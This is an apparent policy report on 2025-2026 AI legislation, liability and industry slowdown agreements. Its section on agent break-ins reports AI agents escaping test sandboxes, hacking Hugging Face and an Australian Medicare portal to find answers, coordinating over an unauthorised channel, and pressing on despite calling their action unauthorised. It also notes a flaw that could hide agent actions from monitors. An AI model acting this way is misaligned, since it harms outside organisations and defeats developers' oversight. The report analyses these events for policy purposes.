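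President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 other states and the District of Columbia objected separately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that the White House's allies also hoped that month to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills.

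The administration also put pressure on Utah, a Republican state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House, proposed HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill would also have required child protection plans from companies with popular chatbots that minors could use, and allowed whistleblowers to sue employers who retaliated. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had the unanimous support of a House committee but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The sequence suggests that the letter mattered, but the bill might have failed without it. Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary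 that June, with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a compromise in a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though states could have continued to regulate how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

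Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. The federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged that the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that its sweeping preemption meant it would do more harm than good as written.

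Obernolte and Trahan then split up the draft. Eleven bills made from it cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The frontier safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### One national rule or state experiments

Supporters of preemption argue that a national market needs one set of rules. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warns that states may define the same product differently or impose conflicting rules. Some online safety laws, for instance, require a company to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data it may collect to do so.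 A large company can hire lawyers to deal with such conflicts, but a small one may have to leave the state. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, argues that fifty different laws would make America fall behind China.

The CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes, so it is weak evidence for what preemption would save.

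Another argument for a national rule is democratic. If three states with a fifth of the population set the standard for everyone, most Americans cannot vote for the lawmakers who wrote it. Some frontier risks, such as a cyberattack by an AI system, also cross state lines immediately. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks of this kind to the federal government and matters like deepfakes and children's safety to the states.

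Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and has not. States can test different approaches, and Congress can then copy what works. Illinois similarly modeled its law on California's and added annual audits. In a June 2026 letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze and warned that technology companies would use it in court against a much wider range of state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Fiefia as saying at a December debate, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

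The argument about conflicting rules is weaker for frontier developers than for other AI companies. The three frontier laws use the same computing threshold and impose nearly the same duties, and they apply to a handful of companies that can easily afford lawyers. Most of the 1,200 state bills cover other matters, such as deepfakes or biased hiring software. The June draft would have left states free to regulate those uses, so it would have removed the rules that conflict least and kept most of the differences between states. A stronger reason for a federal law is that it could provide powers that state laws lack.

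One compromise is a federal "floor", a national minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let the courts resolve any direct conflicts. Companies would still have to keep track of fifty state legislatures, but states could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress.

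### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to make rules and receive incident reports. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years count as "large" and would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending count as "very large". They would also have to hire a government-licensed private body, called an independent verification organisation, to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

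The spending test improves on the state laws, because a research company could spend billions on dangerous models while earning less than $500 million. But the main duties apply only to developers that meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a company that sold nothing would still be exempt from them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider better algorithms when setting the thresholds. Yet better algorithms are the main reason a threshold might need to be lowered, because they let a developer train an equally capable model with less computing power. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

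The bill's most important addition is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer used it only internally. A verification organisation that concluded a model was about to cause a disaster would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if there were no time.

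The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. During that time, the company can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding based on the facts at the time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

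This would give the government authority to act within days, which the state laws do not. The bill also limits that authority. The orders would expire, Congress would receive a copy of each one, and the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., could overturn a final order. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, so a president could not punish a company by inventing an emergency and shutting its model down by decree.

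The limits are weakest during the first 45 days. The Secretary makes the final decision on a company's challenge to the order, and courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. "Imminent" means only "present or impending", which gives wide discretion to the Secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. A mistaken or politically motivated order could therefore stop a company's work for six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. Some delay is hard to avoid if the power is to be useful in an emergency, but letting a judge review the order after a week or two would reduce this danger without making the power much less useful.

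The bill as introduced would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. The preemption clause covered fewer subjects than the three-year freeze in the June draft, but it was permanent. The main federal duties would begin a year after the bill became law, but the preemption clause had no such delay, so the state laws could lapse before anything replaced them. In an endorsement on Capitol Releases, one supporter of the bill asks the sponsors to keep the state laws in force until the federal rules are ready.

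On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline of a new version in which the clause sets a minimum standard, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. This would also close much of the gap in timing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better ones with little human involvement. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

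### After the midterm elections

Trahan rewrote the bill soon after Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Trahan no longer needs Obernolte for a majority in the House. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted and every Democrat supported the bill, an override would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

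A bipartisan floor might be possible, since Fiefia and some other Republicans want state laws to survive. The White House has so far preferred voluntary arrangements, including the accord that six technology companies signed in September. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties in mid-November but was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

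The same applies to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks. According to Crowell & Moring, the abilities by which the bill defines superintelligence include accelerating AI research, getting into secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down.

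This is a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. If speeding up research alone were enough, the ban could cover models that companies already use, given METR's tentative estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. A definition based on abilities avoids the main weakness of a computing threshold, because it would still apply to a dangerous model that took little computing power to train. But someone would have to test for those abilities, and a company eager to release its model would have a reason not to find them.

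Representative Ro Khanna, who cosponsored the ban, plans a separate bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until certain federal safeguards are in place. Other members of Congress propose requiring a shutdown capability or imposing legal liability for hacking by AI agents. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any law that passed would be comprehensive. The next rules to take effect will probably come from the states. The main duties under New York's law begin in January 2027, and the elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments.

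## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and legal responsibility

In 2026, while companies were training or testing their AI agents, some of the agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or searching the web, without a person approving each step. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI and Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, so legal responsibility for the harm depended mostly on older laws on computer crime and compensation.

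### The break-ins

Hugging Face is a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. The agents pooled their findings through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed in the channel. Most agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they expected OpenAI to check how they had found it. The grading did not include such a check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

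In Australia, an internal OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past the blocks on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents.

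Other developers, including Meta and Google, have disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a May attack that forced RubyGems, a software registry, to stop accepting new users. Independent researchers traced that attack to OpenAI agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating.

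### Who knew, and when

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learns of it | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20–21 July | 10 September |
| Authorities learn of it | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 15 September (cyber agency), 19 September (prime minister's office) |
| Public learns of it | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 23 September |
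| OpenAI's legal duty to report | Unclear | None |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. It published a warning and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models four days after that warning, although it had had earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was, and the tests resumed.

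Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it while searching its old records and emailed the agency 84 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. The agency did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. On 18 September, a briefing for the minister called the incident "low impact" and found no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office heard about the breach the next day. On 23 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York and called it unacceptable.

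Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, but the government did not learn of the break-in from that meeting. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first.

No Australian law required OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that whether to report was up to them, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. California's SB 53 was already in force when agents entered Hugging Face, but it mainly covers catastrophic harm, deaths, injuries, and models that deceive their developer in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way on whether the July events qualified. Even if the events did qualify, the law would have required OpenAI to tell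 the state, not Hugging Face.

OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September, with six cases but not the Medicare one. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* explains that incidents affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track". One reason is security, because publicity before a repair can attract other attackers. Services Australia's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The security risk is a reason to delay telling the public, but it does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

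### Suing for the damage

A victim who sues a company for negligence must generally show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused an injury that the law recognises. At a Washington discussion described in Keith's *Panel: AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions* (2026), the former federal official Aaron Rieke argued that courts would look at the company's conduct and would not treat the model as responsible. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, it could cite OpenAI's own technical report, which shows that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

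Proving an injury could be harder. In negligence cases, courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses, and much of the cost of a break-in is staff time and repairs. The Medicare case involved little measurable harm of any kind.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to some defective products and to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants AI developers to face the same product rules as other manufacturers. Those rules would help a customer whose purchased agent caused damage. They would help Hugging Face less, because the model mainly responsible was never for sale. Hugging Face would probably have to argue that testing hacking agents is unusually dangerous, as blasting is, and courts have traditionally put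 few activities in that category.

A Senate discussion draft from March 2026 would remove some of these obstacles. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would allow negligence and strict liability claims against AI developers for financial harm as well as injury, and would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. Such terms affect businesses that buy agents. For example, Dickinson Wright cites one major provider whose contract makes the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A third party like Hugging Face can still sue because it has not signed such a contract.

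### The problem of intent

Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, and in these cases it is hard to find a person who had one. While agents were attacking Hugging Face, one wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. If an employee had written that, a prosecutor could use it as evidence against the employee and perhaps the employer. But a model is not a legal person, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. An employee who worked on its investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

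Some statutes require only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The late-May warnings would be relevant, but if OpenAI's account is right, the people who let the tests resume did not understand those warnings. A large company can thus escape criminal liability because the knowledge was spread among its staff.

*Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, objects to holding developers responsible at all. It compares this to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers drove off in one of its cars. The comparison is reasonable when a criminal misuses somebody else's agent, but it doesn't fit what happened at Hugging Face. No outside criminal misused the agents there, and OpenAI had built them, set their task and run them.

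Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent AI misconduct. Britain already uses this approach against bribery. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Applied to AI agents, the same approach would let a court examine the company's precautions without having to establish what anyone intended.

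### How liability changes spending on safety

Suppose a developer's agents could shut down a group of banks and cause $10 billion of damage. The developer can spend nothing, $10 million or $20 million on containing them. The table gives invented odds for each choice and adds the safety spending to the average damage each party would bear. The two firms are strictly liable, but neither can pay more than it owns.

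| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Cost to a firm with $400m | Cost to a firm with $100m | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $40m | $10m | $1,000m |
| $10m | 4% | $26m | $14m | $410m |
| $20m | 2% | $28m | $22m | $220m |

Without liability, either firm would save money by spending nothing. With liability, the richer firm spends $10 million, because that cuts its expected cost from $40 million to $26 million. It will not spend a second $10 million, because that would reduce its expected payments by only $8 million, even though it would spare everyone else $200 million. The poorer firm spends nothing, because a disaster above $100 million would bankrupt it, so it ignores any damage beyond that amount.

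Negligence can work better than strict liability here. If a court would treat $20 million as reasonable care, the richer firm can spend that much and owe nothing after a disaster. That is less than the $26 million total it can expect if it spends only $10 million on care. But the court has to know how much care was reasonable, which is difficult with a new technology. Negligence also leaves the victims of a careful firm without compensation, and the poorer firm still does best by spending nothing.

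Compulsory insurance is one proposed remedy. An insurer that could check the firm's precautions would charge about $400 million for full cover at a 4 per cent risk and $200 million at 2 per cent, so the firm would choose to spend the extra $10 million on safety. A firm that could not afford the premium could not run the agents. The panel in Washington discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a serious accident at any plant. That act also caps the industry's liability, so the same problem returns for damage above the cap. Insurers have almost no record of AI disasters from which to calculate a premium, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

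The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages, which a court adds to the compensation for the actual loss, to make AI firms pay for risk after smaller accidents. If one break-in in a hundred became the $10 billion disaster, the richer firm would leave $9.6 billion unpaid. Courts could recover this by charging it an extra $97 million for each of the other 99. But a judge would have to know that the odds were one in a hundred and not one in a thousand. American law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If each small break-in cost its victim $5 million, the extra charge would be 19 times the loss.

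Critics also object to the cost of liability. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that an earlier liability bill would make companies spend time and money on precautions instead of on keeping America's lead in AI. In the example, though, the precautions cost $20 million and prevent $800 million of expected damage. The objection is stronger if courts set the standard too high, or if foreign rivals would cause the same damage anyway.

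### The American response

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. According to press reports, the inquiry began before OpenAI admitted its role at Hugging Face, so the break-ins cannot have been its only cause.

Hawley opened a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September and held a hearing on the 30th. He said Altman had declined to appear before the Senate. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, and asked for more public reporting of incidents. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Other Republicans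 on the panel talked more about staying ahead of China.

The next day Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

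This would largely solve the problem of intent. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in July, so it could hardly deny knowing about that ability, and a trial would depend on its safeguards. Courts would still have to decide which safeguards are reasonable. The threat of prison could also influence executives when damages would exceed the company's assets, although it would not compensate anyone.

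In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would also let people sue developers and operators over hacking by agents, according to Crowell & Moring. Neither bill is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in January. Lau and colleagues say Democrats plan to use their new majorities to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

### The Australian response

A parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Kwon apologised and described the notifications as "voluntary actions", saying the company had been trying to work out a standard for them. He said that OpenAI now monitors training in real time and would notify victims before it fully understood an incident. OpenAI had just told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

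On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Albanese promised mandatory incident reporting and a regulator that could test models and impose large penalties. The review had recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which is sensible because fear of punishment gives companies a reason to keep quiet. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027 and has not released the review's findings.

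OpenAI will probably face no punishment for the Medicare breach. Computer intrusion is a crime in Australia, and the government's taskforce was asked to consider whether an offence had occurred. But the federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

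### Present and missing functions

The institutions did best at undoing mistakes. Hugging Face contained the attack, Services Australia took its portal offline the day it confirmed the weakness, and OpenAI quarantined the model and delayed some of its largest training runs. It helped that Hugging Face is a capable technology company and that Services Australia kept no patient records on the portal. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke says that attackers now exploit a newly found weakness in about ten hours, down from two and a half years. At that speed, checking an inbox once a day is too slow.

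What outsiders learned depended on what OpenAI chose to share. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page study therefore could not cover the missed warnings in May or the discovery on 19 July.

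OpenAI stopped the tests itself, and no American official had clear power to order it to do so. The FRONTIER Act would create that power through emergency orders, but only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". A break-in that exposed limited private data might not qualify.

Responsibility for harm was even weaker. Hugging Face could sue, but the law was uncertain, and the Australian authorities had no case. OpenAI has apologised and says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching for other incidents, but this spending is voluntary and the company can stop it.

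The lack of a duty to tell victims promptly would be the easiest of these gaps to fill. Such a duty would not require proof of intent or an estimate of catastrophic damage, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law.

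## Agreements to slow AI development

After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily halted some of their work, and their chief executives said that the whole industry should slow down. But both companies and their rivals kept releasing stronger models. The executives may still have been sincere, because a company that slows down alone falls behind the others, so each may race even if all would prefer a slower pace.

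### Why rivals race, and what inspection changes

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose between racing and slowing down to do more safety work. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows down, company A scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A races whatever B does, and B does the same. They end up with 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises does not help, because either company would still gain by breaking its word. Two states can face the same choice.

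Now suppose the companies agree to slow down and let in inspectors, who have an 80 per cent chance of catching a secret breach early. If they catch one, the other company starts racing too, and both score 1. A company that cheats then gets 4 points one time in five and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.6, while its honest rival averages 0.8.

| | B keeps the deal | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
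| A cheats | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

A company that expects its rival to keep the deal now does best to keep it too, because its payoff is 3 rather than 1.6, so mutual restraint has become stable. But a company that expects its rival to cheat still does slightly better by cheating, so a race is also stable. Inspection therefore has to be believable as well as accurate.

The more winning alone is worth, the more reliably cheating must be detected to deter it. With these scores, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection is above one in three. If winning alone were worth 10 points, the chance would have to be above 78 per cent. AI that helps to build its successors could make winning alone more valuable in this way, and it would also leave less time to catch up with a party that cheats.

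A law with penalties can do more than inspection alone. If a company that races would pay a fine worth more than 1 point on average, slowing down is its best choice whatever its rival does, so neither company has to trust the other.

All of this assumes that both sides prefer a joint slowdown to an open race, because inspectors cannot persuade a side to slow down if it would rather race. President Trump answered calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told AI companies to police themselves without a cartel.

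### What the companies and governments promised

None of the main promises of 2026 comes with a penalty, and outsiders can check only some of them.

| Promise | Who can check it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Mainly Anthropic | Criticism; Anthropic can also rewrite the policy |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators, as far as the companies let them | The evaluators can report it |
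| OpenAI's training pause | Mainly OpenAI | Nothing fixed |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Evaluators, if Anthropic shows them the records | Nothing fixed |
| White House Accord | Auditors the companies hire | No legal penalty |
| US-China incident alerts | Each government, from its own intelligence | Nothing fixed |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include an unconditional pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the first table, a company with an unconditional pledge risks scoring 0. Anthropic stopped accepting that risk, which it could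 do without anyone's consent. As thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53, so changing the scaling policy need not change the company's legal obligations to the state.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown seven months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

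1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The essay links to an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but signing such a letter creates no legal duty. Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan.

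Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October. thezvi argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic's removal of material from METR's November report is consistent with this. A rival deciding whether to slow down has to rely on METR's account of evidence that the rival cannot read.

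Critics also question the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Companies routinely pay their own financial auditors, so payment alone does not disqualify an evaluator, but a regulator would be better placed than Anthropic to choose the evaluators.

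### The pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, and again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and routes to the live internet, which OpenAI says it closed.

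METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to resume. The pause did not cover product launches. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Freedom Bunker reports.

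Anthropic's delay is longer but narrower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

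Some critics think Anthropic missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. In late October, the company's share prospectus had disclosed a postponement of more than a month, describing it as a way to protect the model from theft. That supports Anthropic's account of its motives more than the critics', though a company might delay a model for security even without a race. Anthropic also launched two stronger models on 9 November, before it announced the hold on releases. "We called for pacing, not pausing," its head of product management for research told CNBC.

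There is little sign that Anthropic's example has slowed its rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which self-improvement takes off and runs through six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, much less than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain in September. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Six of those waits would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could keep using older models for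 research during each wait.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to follow up on the findings. These commitments do not limit how fast a company can develop its models.

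The accord names no agency to supervise it and does not specify what the auditors must test, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals and the public might never hear of a failure. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach "self-policing". A new Super Intelligence Force of senior officials is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

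The accord now has some deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees "will aim" to review compliance by the same date. Outsiders will at least be able to see which companies have hired an auditor, but a company that misses a deadline still faces no penalty.

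### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to slow development could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A company is free to slow down alone but risks falling behind, and an agreement that would protect it from that risk may be illegal.

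Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The suit may fail, because executives can say similar things without having agreed on anything. It still gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of AI development with rivals.
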